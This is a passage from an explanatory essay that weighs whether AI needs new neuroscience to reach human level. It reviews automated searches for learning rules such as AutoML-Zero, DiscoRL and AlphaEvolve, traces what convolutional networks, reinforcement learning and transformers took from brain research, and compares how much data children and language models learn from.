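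Ahuja and Schmidt also distinguish between the computation evolution used and the computation people would need for a similar search with modern tools. People could give their search a head start. Suppose they already had a simulated brain as capable as an ape's and had to repeat only the six million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. Simulating ten million individuals over that period, with 10¹¹ neurons each and 1 FLOP per neuron per second, would take about 2 × 10³² FLOP. That is still about 200,000 times more than Astra's training took, and the estimate is probably too low because human neurons have many synapses. But it is about a billion times less than the lowest estimate for all of brain evolution. Chips would take about sixty years to improve that much at the rate Shulman and Bostrom cite. Neuroscience and engineering could each supply part of such a head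 start.

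## What automated searches for learning rules have found

The calculations of how much computation a search would need rest on assumptions about how rare good learning rules are. Researchers have also run such searches since 1990, and several have found rules that work. What we can conclude from these results about the need for neuroscience depends on how much knowledge the researchers supplied at the start and where it came from.

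### Chalmers's evolved rule

The philosopher David Chalmers, who later reduced the evolutionary argument to two premises, ran an early search for learning rules. In *The Evolution of Learning* (1990), he gave neural networks random weights and no way to learn, then used simulated evolution to look for a rule that would change the weights usefully. The networks had two to seven inputs, one output and no middle layer.

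He let each change in a weight depend on four quantities available at the connection: the input a, the output o, the correct answer t and the current weight w. The rule could combine these quantities and their products:

Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot).

Each 35-bit string set the eleven constants of a learning rule. For example, a positive k₈ with the other terms at zero gives Hebb's rule. Chalmers evolved a population of 40 strings for 1,000 generations. To score a rule, he used it to train new networks on about 20 simple tasks, such as reporting whether the fifth input was on. A score of 50% meant a network had learned nothing.

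Over ten runs, the best rules averaged 92.3%. In about a fifth of runs, evolution produced the delta rule, Δw = ηa(t − o), which engineers already knew. Gradient descent gives the same formula in the one-weight example.

About one in 1.5 million possible strings encodes a version of the delta rule. Each run tested at most 40,000 strings, so random guessing would have found one in roughly 3% of runs. Selection therefore helped, but Chalmers's choice of a formula with so few possibilities helped much more. He acknowledged that critics might accuse him of using prior knowledge, and warned that evolving backpropagation in this way would require either a very complex coding or one "rigged in advance".

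He also found that evolution produced a general learning rule only when it used varied tasks. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on that task but 53% on new ones. Rules evolved on about ten tasks did nearly as well on new tasks as on the ones used to evolve them.

### AutoML-Zero

Thirty years later, *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed much of the prior knowledge. The team, at Google, evolved whole learning programs from up to 65 basic operations, chosen because people typically learn them by the end of high school. They excluded derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make a prediction and one to learn from the correct answer. All three parts usually started empty. Mutations added or removed an instruction, changed what an instruction acted on, or replaced an entire part with random instructions.

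Good programs were extremely rare. On one of the easiest tasks, fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in ten million did better than a standard method, even though the researchers had fixed the program's length and allowed only the operations it needed. Evolution succeeded five times as often as random guessing. On harder tasks, good programs could be as rare as one in a trillion, and evolution's advantage grew. Friedberg's machine of 1958 had done worse than chance, but these results show that selection among programs can work if partial successes are worth keeping.

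The best-known result came from tasks in which a two-layer "teacher" network with random weights supplied the correct answers. When there was only one teacher, evolution produced a program with that teacher's weights built in. No fixed set of weights could match many teachers, and on those tasks evolution reinvented backpropagation, producing a program that calculated the error, carried it back through the second layer and corrected both layers. Real and colleagues had made this easier by allowing only the operations that such a network needs and by fixing the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

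A freer search built programs of any length from 58 operations for predicting and learning, and tested them on distinguishing pairs of categories of small photographs. It ran 10,000 processes for five days, each on its own processor core. At the speeds the researchers give, that is enough to go through roughly ten to forty trillion programs. In 13 of 20 experiments, the program it found beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent. The best program, after the researchers tuned its constants, classified 84.1% of new photographs correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network. This program used several techniques that engineers had already discovered, such as adding noise to the input and scaling every gradient to the same length.

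This is the clearest case of a search that found a learning rule without neuroscience, since it did not start with a neural network. But the program it found was tiny by modern standards. The available operations couldn't express some techniques that large networks depend on, and each extra layer would have had to evolve separately.

### A reinforcement learning rule found by machine

Chalmers thought an evolutionary search was more likely to find something new in reinforcement learning, where a learner receives rewards instead of correct answers and good rules are harder to design. For a long time, such searches did not work very well. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) describes a rule that a Google DeepMind team found by training on toy problems. It beat a standard rule at one Atari video game, learned slowly at another and got stuck at a third. Two years later, *Discovered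 Policy Optimisation* noted that searches with little built-in structure had still not outperformed rules designed by people.

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at DeepMind (2025) published a method called DiscoRL in *Nature*, in which the learning rule is itself a neural network. This rule network receives a game-playing agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets, which are the actions and predictions the agent should move towards. Ordinary gradient descent then changes the agent's weights to match. The rule network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first. DiscoRL improves it by calculating how a small change to the rule would have affected the rewards the agents later earned.

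The one-weight example shows how a computer can calculate this. Suppose the rule is Δw = kxy and the search can change only k. With k = 0.1 this is Hebb's rule, which moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.55, away from the target of 0. The error after that step is ½(0.5 + 0.5k)², and its slope with respect to k is 0.5(0.5 + 0.5k), which is 0.275 when k = 0.1. The slope is positive, so a smaller k would have been better. Lowering k by 0.275 gives −0.175, and the new rule moves the weight from 0.5 to about 0.41, closer to the target. The search found this better rule without trying any random alternatives.

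DiscoRL's rule network has many adjustable numbers and each agent takes many steps, so the computer has to calculate gradients of gradients. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that reduces the memory needed for this calculation by more than a factor of ten in some cases, and the DiscoRL team used it.

Oh and colleagues found one rule, Disco57, by training agents on 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, by adding 46 environments. They then froze the rules and used them to train new agents. The rules outperformed the best existing ones on some difficult benchmarks and were competitive on others, including games not used in the search. They also worked for agents with many more weights and much more experience than those in the search. Lehman (2025) points out in a commentary, *AI that develops its own algorithms*,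 that the rules' performance rose with the number of different training environments, much as Chalmers had found with his simple tasks.

The researchers had also assigned no meaning to some of the agents' predictions. The search found uses for these predictions, which came to carry information about large upcoming rewards and how varied the agent's choices would soon be.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested Disco103 against DQN, a well-known human-designed rule, on six tasks. The agents were small and received the state of each game as a list of numbers instead of images.

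| Task (higher is better) | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six games. Each agent had only 4 million steps of experience, compared with 200 million in DeepMind's tests of its rule, so the result does not contradict the better scores in *Nature*. But it does show that a discovered rule isn't always better, even on games used to discover it.

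Disco103 has done better in some unfamiliar settings. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) used it to train agents that had to cooperate, although the search that found Disco103 had used only agents working alone. In a cooking game, agents trained with a human-designed rule called MAPPO did well with their usual partners but averaged 3.0 points with unfamiliar ones, compared with 10.0 for agents trained with Disco103. In a navigation task, Disco103 was behind after a short period of training but ahead after eight times as much.

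The search for Disco103 used 2,048 specialised processor cores for 60 hours, according to Gaspard. Even at a generous 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per core, the total would be less than 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is about a twenty-thousandth of the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra, and a tiny fraction of the 10⁴¹ FLOP that Cotra estimates repeating evolution would take.

The search took little computation largely because of what people contributed. They designed the agents' networks, used gradients both to train the agents and to improve the rule, and chose games with built-in scores. None of this required knowing how synapses change. Because the games supplied the rewards, the search also leaves open Marblestone's question about where good reward functions come from.

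Gaspard tried to remove one of these contributions, the human-designed games. He generated games from random neural networks and used sixteen of them to discover a new learning rule. The rule did better than its untrained starting point on all 26 games he tested, including six designed by people, but worse than DQN on most of them. He also used an existing learning rule, a close relative of DQN, to help choose the generated games, keeping only those in which it could learn something beyond simple patterns of action.

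### Language models that propose the changes

Most random changes to a program break it. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, reduces this problem by having a language model propose the changes. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, the model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually provided by the user, scores the new versions. The model's changes are informed by the large amount of human programming and mathematics it has learned from.

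People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's users describe the problem and typically supply a simple program to start from. Experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) applied AlphaEvolve to algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. One family of these algorithms plays a game repeatedly and tracks regret, or how much better each alternative action would have done. The team started from a strong human-designed algorithm in this family and let Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite three parts of its code. The score was exploitability, or how much players could gain by switching to the best reply to their opponents.

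The search used four small games. The resulting algorithm was tested on those four and 14 others, and it had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18. Its most important new feature was that it ignored the first 500 of 1,000 rounds when averaging its strategy. It also had complications that mostly suited the four training games. When Li and colleagues removed these, exploitability typically rose about sixfold on the training games but fell by about a quarter on the others. So a person still had to work out which parts of the algorithm were general. These algorithms also adjust tables of regrets instead of the weights of a neural network, so they are only indirect evidence about how to train one.

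*CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThetaEvolve* that AlphaEvolve relies on several leading language models, none of which learn from the search. In their own version, the model can learn from it.

In 2026, several teams used language models to search for better ways to train neural networks:

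- Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, started from GRPO, an established method for training language models with rewards. Their AI agents tested 64 candidate algorithms on mathematical reasoning and found several improvements.
- *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes an agent that modified Muon, a recent method for turning gradients into weight changes. After more than 40 experiments, the agent's version predicted text about 5% better than Muon and 8% better than the long-dominant AdamW, as measured by perplexity.
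- *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that prohibited the standard mechanisms of reinforcement learning. It still found rules that were competitive on several tasks once the researchers had tuned their settings.
- *CliffSearch* (2026) reports a less successful attempt. In one set-up, none of the new training methods beat Adam, the human-designed method from which the search had begun.

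The first two searches improved methods that already worked well. The third is better evidence of how much information a search must be given, but its language model's training text presumably described the prohibited mechanisms and many alternatives to them. That text must also have included neuroscience papers, so some ideas in these rules may have come from the study of the brain. Any such ideas had already been published, so engineers did not have to wait for a full account of synaptic learning.

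Google DeepMind (2026) lists new models for neuroscience among AlphaEvolve's results, alongside better building blocks for neural networks. If these models are right, automated search could help explain the brain as well as reduce the need for an explanation.

Some recent searches work without a language model and look for short formulas, as Chalmers did. *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) tested 30 combinations of network and task. In 25 of them, the search found a rule that beat the best established method, even with the established methods tuned. The winning rules shared no common form, and no one has yet shown that they work well in large networks. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) restricts the search to simple combinations of a connection's weight and the activity on either side of it, partly because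 of doubts that brains could use backpropagation. Neuroscience therefore influenced where the researchers looked, as it did in the searches over biological plasticity rules.

### Evolution strategies on large networks

Evolution strategies search for good weights instead of a learning rule. They try many random changes to the weights and average them according to their scores. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that this method can handle modern language models, which most researchers had assumed it could not. The team adjusted all the weights of models with billions of them to improve performance on particular tasks, without using backpropagation at this stage.

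The models had already been through ordinary training, though, so most of their learning had come from backpropagation. This may also explain why so few trials were enough. A trained model can already partly do the task, so it may need to change its weights in only a few independent directions to improve, an advantage that a network with random weights doesn't have.

The language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained from scratch is therefore a better test of what random variation can do alone. Their method, EGGROLL, made populations of more than a million practical by using fewer random numbers to generate changes to the weights. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, changing every weight independently takes nearly 17 million random numbers. EGGROLL can instead draw one number for each input and one for each output, 8,192 in total, and change each weight by the product of the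 numbers for the input and output it connects.

A single change of this kind is very restricted, because every row of weights changes in the same pattern. But the sum of 4,096 or more of them can move the weights in any direction. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) explains that the computer doesn't have to store the changes, since it can regenerate the same random numbers when it needs them.

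That paper applies EGGROLL to networks whose units communicate by spikes, as neurons do. Gradient descent is awkward for these networks because a spike either happens or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect. Evolution strategies need only the final score, so in principle they could train fairly brain-like networks even if nobody knew how real synapses learn, though the number of trials might be prohibitive at the scale of a human brain.

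### What guided the searches

The most successful searches used little or nothing from neuroscience beyond the basic idea of a neural network, but all of them relied on other help.

| Search | What people supplied | Did the search use gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | A formula with ten terms and a set of simple tasks | No |
| Real and colleagues | Basic operations, a three-part program and tasks with correct answers | No, but it discovered them |
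| Oh and colleagues | The agents' networks and up to 103 environments with rewards | Yes, for both the agents and the rule |
| Li and colleagues | A strong starting algorithm, a language model and four games | No, though training the language model did |
| Qiu and colleagues | A trained language model and a score for each task | No, though training the language model did |

These results are strong evidence against the strict argument's premise that only knowledge of the brain can narrow the search enough. DiscoRL narrowed its search with calculus, and AlphaEvolve used human code and mathematics. The results are much weaker evidence against the premise that unguided search is hopeless. In the AutoML-Zero experiments, acceptable programs could be as rare as one in a trillion even for trivial tasks, and guessing failed completely on moderately hard ones.

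Someone who thinks neuroscience must come first could reply that these rules are all for narrow tasks and that many are variations on gradient descent. If human-level intelligence requires a kind of learning that gradients can't provide, a search that starts from gradient methods might never find that kind of learning. AutoML-Zero found gradient descent without starting from it, but this suggests only that gradients work well on small problems with clear answers.

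The computation needed to test each candidate may be less of an obstacle than it seemed. Disco57 and Disco103 trained agents much larger than those used to find them, so a search can sometimes test rules on small agents and apply the best one at a larger scale. This doesn't always work, since feedback alignment did well on handwritten digits but badly on ImageNet.

Both Chalmers and DeepMind also found that varied tasks led to more general rules. A search for a learner as general as a person would probably need tasks that reward such generality and a reliable way to score performance on them. Nobody has yet built a full set of these tasks, and it isn't obvious that understanding synapses better would help.

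## What AI has achieved with and without neuroscience

People rather than automated searches designed most of the systems that come closest to human-level AI, so it matters how much they took from neuroscience. In *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, a report on a 2024 Stanford symposium, Huckins writes that "ChatGPT wouldn't exist without neuroscience." That may well be true, but even if AI owes its existence to an idea from 1943, it might still need nothing that neuroscientists have yet to discover.

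### Model neurons

In a 1943 paper, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. A model neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both inputs are on, and "or" if it fires when at least one is on. Networks of these neurons can evaluate more complicated logical statements. When John von Neumann set out the architecture of modern computers two years later, theirs was the only paper he cited, according to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*.

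The historian Matthew Cobb says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) that the 1943 scheme is "complete rubbish" as a description of real nervous systems. The most important idea AI took from neuroscience therefore turned out to be wrong about neurons. Engineers could use it anyway, because they needed units that compute and didn't much care whether the units resembled cells.

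Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was the first well-known neural network that learned. It read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right. Quanta Magazine traces its ability to learn to Hebb's idea that experience changes the connections between neurons. But the perceptron changed its weights according to whether its predictions were right, which Hebb had not proposed. The delta rule that Chalmers's search found works in much the same way.

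Backpropagation extended this correction to deep networks, and Quanta Magazine notes that it "wasn't directly based in neuroscience". Its benefits came slowly. Networks reached three layers in the 1990s, and dozens or hundreds only in the 2010s, after programmers learned to run many calculations at once on suitable chips.

Some of the smaller contributions credited to neuroscience are doubtful. The Transmitter's essay lists dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, as inspired by synapses that fail to transmit a signal. Dropout's inventors instead compared it to sexual reproduction, which forces each gene to work with many different genes.

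### Convolutional networks

The convolutional network is the best example of AI drawing directly on neuroscience. This design is behind most of the advances in computer vision that impressed DiCarlo. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to light in one small part of the visual field. They later found cells that respond to more complex patterns. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on these findings in 1980. In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues used backpropagation to train a similar network to read handwritten digits.

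A convolutional network takes two steps to reduce the number of weights. Suppose an image has 100 × 100 pixels and the first layer has one unit for each pixel. Ignoring the edges of the image, the numbers are:

| How the layer is connected | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Every unit to every pixel | 100 million |
| Each unit to a 5 × 5 patch, with its own weights | 250,000 |
| Each unit to a 5 × 5 patch, with all units sharing the same weights | 25 |

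The first reduction, by a factor of 400, follows the brain, but sharing weights, which reduces the number by a further factor of 10,000, contradicts it. Hubel and Wiesel had found that cells differ a good deal in the size and shape of the area they respond to, so they can't all be copies of one another. Sharing weights was still very useful in practice, because a network with fewer weights needs fewer examples. It also lets the network recognise a cat in one corner after seeing cats in another.

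Neuroscience gave engineers a good starting point, and they improved on it by ignoring some of the data. They did so without knowing how synapses in the visual cortex change, which is knowledge that must come first according to the strict argument.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning has roots in the study of animals, though more in psychology than in neuroscience. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto wanted both to explain how animals learn and to build machines that learn. In 1981 they published a model of conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Over the next few years Sutton worked out temporal-difference learning, which many later systems use. Its central quantity is

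δ = r + γV′ − V,

where V is the reward the learner expected, r is the reward it has just received, V′ is what it now expects from here on, and γ is a discount for delay. If δ is positive, things are going better than expected.

Suppose a bell always comes before a drop of juice worth 1, and future rewards are not discounted. Before any learning, the juice is a surprise, so δ is 1 when it arrives. After learning, the bell predicts the juice, so δ is 0 when the juice arrives and 1 at the bell, which is itself unexpected. If the juice fails to come, δ is −1 when it was due.

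In the 1990s neuroscientists found that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave very much like the prediction error in temporal-difference learning, an AI algorithm. The theory that these neurons signal prediction errors is one of the most successful in neuroscience, but the algorithm came first. Sutton and Barto already had most of the relevant facts about animal behaviour in 1981, but getting from those facts to the algorithm still took years of work on the mathematical problem.

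The Kalman filter is a purer example of ideas moving from engineering to neuroscience. It estimates something that keeps changing, such as a spacecraft's position, by combining a prediction with each new noisy measurement. Murray recounts in *The promise of NeuroAI* that Rudolf Kálmán published the filter in 1960 and NASA engineers adapted it for navigation to the Moon. In 1995, cognitive scientists found that the filter predicted how people judge the position of their hand in the dark, and in 2007 theorists proposed a circuit of neurons that could compute it.

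### The transformer

Language models depend on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language networks were recurrent, partly because the brain is. They processed one word at a time and carried information about earlier words forward in their activity. This made long passages hard to learn from, because training had to send the error back through every word. Over 100 steps, an error multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows nearly 14,000-fold.

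A transformer avoids this with a calculation called attention, which links each word directly to the others it can use. In "the dog chased the cat until it got tired", the network computes one list of numbers from "it" and another from each earlier word, and multiplies them to get a score for each pair. If "dog" scores 2, "cat" scores 0 and the other words are ignored, the network turns the scores into shares of e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88 for "dog" and 0.12 for "cat". It then updates "it" with a mixture of the two in those proportions.

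An ordinary unit in a neural network multiplies a signal by a stored weight, but attention multiplies two signals together, which The Transmitter's essay calls an awkward operation to carry out with neurons. The essay also points out that transformers have no internal sense of time, so ChatGPT could not wait ten seconds before naming the capital of Canada without running a separate program.

Murray describes a network with an attention-like step that neuroscientists built in 1998 to model how objects catch the eye. Machine-learning researchers took little notice of it. In 2014 computer scientists struggling to translate long sentences independently invented their own version, and in 2017 the transformer dropped recurrence altogether. In Murray's view, imitating the brain had held language networks back.

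That goes a bit far, since recurrent networks were also the obvious way to handle words that arrive in order. Engineers have also returned to related designs because transformers use so much energy. But Zador, the leading advocate of NeuroAI, concedes the main point in the interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI* (Middlebrooks, 2024), where he calls transformers "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI".

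Since then neuroscientists have looked for attention in the brain. In a 2021 study, transformers predicted people's brain activity during language tasks far better than other models did. Theorists have suggested that astrocytes, cells that support neurons, or brief Hebbian changes at synapses might compute something like attention. Murray says nobody has conclusive evidence for either.

### How to measure the debt

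The cognitive scientist Sam Gershman concluded from this history in 2024 that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. In a passage that Murray quotes, he wrote that the strongest constraints on an algorithm "will always come from the structure of the problems that need to be solved". One of his reasons is that researchers need some idea of what a circuit might be computing before recordings of the brain can confirm it, and that idea has often come from engineering or physics.

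Gershman thinks neuroscience can help check algorithms. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists later find it in the brain, that is "a pretty good clue that the algorithm is on the right track". But the clue is weaker if neuroscientists mainly search for algorithms that engineers have already made famous, because they would find many matches and seldom notice what the brain does differently.

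In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, October 2026), Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, tried to settle how closely the two fields are connected by analysing which papers cite which. He reports that the connection is real and strengthening, but narrow. Neuroscientists mostly take tools from AI, and much of what AI researchers take from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks AI's recent achievements owe neuroscience "surprisingly little in their actual machinery and operating principles".

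Two commentaries listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page disagree with him. One says that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence, and proposes following the people who carried ideas between the fields. The other emphasises that the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and that many design choices in current AI tools resemble supposed properties of the brain.

Both objections have some force. Someone who builds a convolutional network today will cite other engineers rather than Hubel and Wiesel, so neuroscience's oldest and largest contributions are the easiest to miss. The share of AI papers that draw on neuroscience can also fall while their number rises. If the total grows from 10,000 to 100,000 a year and the number that draw on neuroscience grows from 1,000 to 3,000, the share drops from 10% to 3%, even though there is three times as much brain-inspired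 work to learn from.

Neither objection helps the strict argument much. A parallel between a design and the brain doesn't show that one came from the other, as the history of attention mechanisms illustrates. Counting people trained in neuroscience makes the field's influence on AI larger but harder to specify. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, trained as a neuroscientist, and *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) argues for learning from the brain. His company later produced DiscoRL and AlphaEvolve, which rely on gradients and on human code. His training may have shaped how he thought about intelligence without leaving any trace in those algorithms.

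Bavaresco (2026) points out in *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* that when a brain-inspired design succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the inspiration made it work or the long hours of debugging and adjusting settings that networks need. This complicates any way of counting such successes. Failures also tend to go unpublished. If a hundred teams try the same useless idea from neuroscience and one in twenty sees an improvement by luck, readers may find five papers in its favour and none against.

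David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist who has spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, discussed the same history in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026). According to a caption to the interview, AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and neuroscience "may still unveil secrets for AI" in the long term. Someone on either side of the debate could accept that forecast.

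### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A computer has checked every step of the proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

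AI is also good at more routine expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished, well-defined calculations from theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer to 49, for under $3 each on average.

Engineers built these systems without an account of how synapses learn, because none exists. Neuroscientists still don't know whether the cortex uses anything like backpropagation. AI companies publish few details of their latest designs, so these may borrow from neuroscience in undisclosed ways, but they could only borrow ideas that neuroscientists already had.

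This doesn't quite refute the strict argument, which concerns AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, because AI still does worse on some. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better research proposal on AI safety in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

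Someone who still holds the strict view therefore has to explain why judging research proposals needs a theory of synapses when proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't. The difference might be a shortage of feedback. A proof can be checked, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from every mistake, whereas nobody knows for years whether a research proposal was good. But it isn't clear how knowledge of synapses would supply more feedback.

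By one measure, progress has also sped up. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does. If it gives the right word a probability of 1/8, its loss on that word is log₂ 8, or 3 bits; at a probability of 1/4, the loss is 2 bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI published its models' losses on its own computer code, which the models had not seen in training. METR calculated from these losses, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

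Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown instead. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computation roughly multiplies the removable part of the loss by a constant below 1. If the constant is 0.89 and the removable part starts at 1 bit, three such increases reduce it to 0.89, then 0.79, then 0.70, so each increase gains less than the one before. To make faster progress, a company has to increase computation much more quickly or find better methods or data.

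Any of these could explain the faster fall, and the record covers only one company's models on one kind of text. Still, it is some evidence against the claim that AI without new neuroscience was about to stall. OpenAI adds that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If so, AI systems may produce the next ideas about how networks should learn before neuroscience does.

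### How much a learner has to read

Brains learn from far less experience than machines do, which is the strongest remaining evidence that they have something machines lack. In *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks*, published in The Transmitter, Zador writes that models such as GPT-4 trained on dozens of terabytes of text, many orders of magnitude more than a toddler needs to learn to speak.

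At six bytes a word, 20 terabytes of text is about 3.3 trillion words. A child who hears 20,000 words a day hears 73 million in ten years. The model's training text is about 45,000 times as large, and the child would need about 450,000 years to hear that many words.

The ratio is real, but it compares learners with different tasks. The model has to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages as well as ordinary speech, and no ten-year-old knows all that. A better test is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears and measure how well it learns the language. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 10 million words or at most 100 million, which is roughly what a child has heard by the early teens.

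On the challenge's tests of grammar and basic sentence comprehension, the best models in the first round beat some that had trained on trillions of words. The best models used an improved transformer, and entrants could show a model the same text many times. Many teams tried a more childlike method, starting the model on simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, but this mostly did not help. In the 2024 round, no entry that learned from both pictures and text beat the organisers' baseline models. Performance rose with the amount of computation used in training.

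A machine can therefore learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, using an ordinary learning rule and extra computation. The small models are still far from matching a teenager, who can also hold a conversation, plan a trip and learn a card game in five minutes. But the result suggests that language models train on so many more words than a child encounters partly because engineers have had no reason to use less text.

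The results of the childlike lessons are only weak evidence against Marblestone's suggestion that children in effect follow a curriculum. The teams ordered the text by simple measures of difficulty, whereas the curriculum he has in mind is based on inborn goals.

A child also takes in more than words. If the eyes send the brain about a million bytes a second, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day receives 160 terabytes through them in ten years, eight times as much as the model's text. But sight can't explain how children learn to talk from fewer words than the model, because blind children learn to talk well too.

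A Quanta Magazine comparison of the energy use of brains and machines raises the question of whether hundreds of millions of years of evolution should count as part of a brain's training. If so, a child's efficiency with words is partly the result of evolution.

### Learning after training

People also keep learning, whereas a language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. The model retains what it picks up during a conversation only while the text is in its context window. In the January 2026 workshop report, Sejnowski still included thinking that continues after a conversation ends among the things AI lacked.

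Engineers can't just leave the learning rule switched on, because learning a new task tends to damage what a network learned before. For example, a network might have two inputs and the output y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 0. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 1. Gradient descent raises the two weights equally, to 0.5 each. In task B, only the first input is on and the correct output is 0. Training on B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 0.5, so the output on task A falls from 1 to 0.5.

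The network could do both tasks perfectly with w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. It missed this solution because training on task B did not penalize errors on task A. If training alternates between the tasks, w₂ rises to 0.75, then 0.875, and gradually approaches 1. Mixing old examples with new ones is therefore a standard remedy. It works, but it requires keeping the old examples and training on them again.

Brains seem to manage with much less repetition, and neuroscientists have several ideas about how. One is that brains control plasticity in particular dendrites, as in the Munich simulation. Another involves neuromodulators, chemicals that act slowly on whole regions of the brain and help it adapt to new situations. Quanta Magazine reports that Srikanth Ramaswamy's team at Newcastle University has proposed giving artificial networks something similar. In small networks, prospective configuration also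 caused less forgetting than backpropagation. These are some of the best candidates for a detail of brain learning that engineers would want, though the evidence for each so far comes from theory or small simulations.

Meanwhile, engineers work around the problem by lengthening the text a model can take in at once, or by letting it write notes to reread later. A model can learn a surprising amount this way, including the rules of an unfamiliar game, without any change to its weights. This works less well for skills that are hard to put into words. After a year in the job, an office worker knows whom to ask and which instructions to ignore, but could not have written most of it down.

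### Whether the gaps have to be closed

Byrnes and Marblestone both think that a child's efficiency points to something that AI researchers have not yet built. Even if they are right, the missing piece need not be a rule for changing synapses. It depends on why children learn so fast:

| Possible reason | What a machine would need | Would an account of synapses help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited wiring, as Zador emphasises | A better starting network | Only indirectly |
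| Inborn training signals, as Marblestone suspects | Better reward functions | Not much |
| A better learning algorithm in the cortex | That algorithm or one as good | Yes |
| More senses, and the chance to act | Video, robots or simulated worlds | No |

The learning algorithm matters more in Byrnes's theory than in Zador's. If the cortex starts with no useful content, inherited knowledge can't explain how quickly it learns, so the explanation must lie in the algorithm and its training signals. Byrnes's view gives a stronger reason to study synapses than Zador's does. But Byrnes wants to know what the algorithm does and is content to ignore much of how cells carry it out. Engineers might also find the algorithm without starting from neuroscience, as they found attention.

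The other reply is that a machine can match people without learning as they do. A company has to train a model only once and can then copy it as often as it likes, which parents can't do with an educated child, so the company can justify training it on 45,000 childhoods' worth of text. Someone who needs a calculation done presumably doesn't mind how much text the model was trained on.

This reply works wherever data is plentiful or easy to generate. Mathematics is an ideal case, because a computer can generate problems and check the answers. The reply works less well for a robot that has to practise in real time, a disease with forty known patients, or a firm whose staff have never written down their methods. Nobody can collect 45,000 times more experience in these cases. A machine might manage with what it has learned elsewhere, as a good doctor does with a rare disease. Engineers can find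 out how well this works by building larger models and testing them.

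## Forecasts that rested on progress in neuroscience

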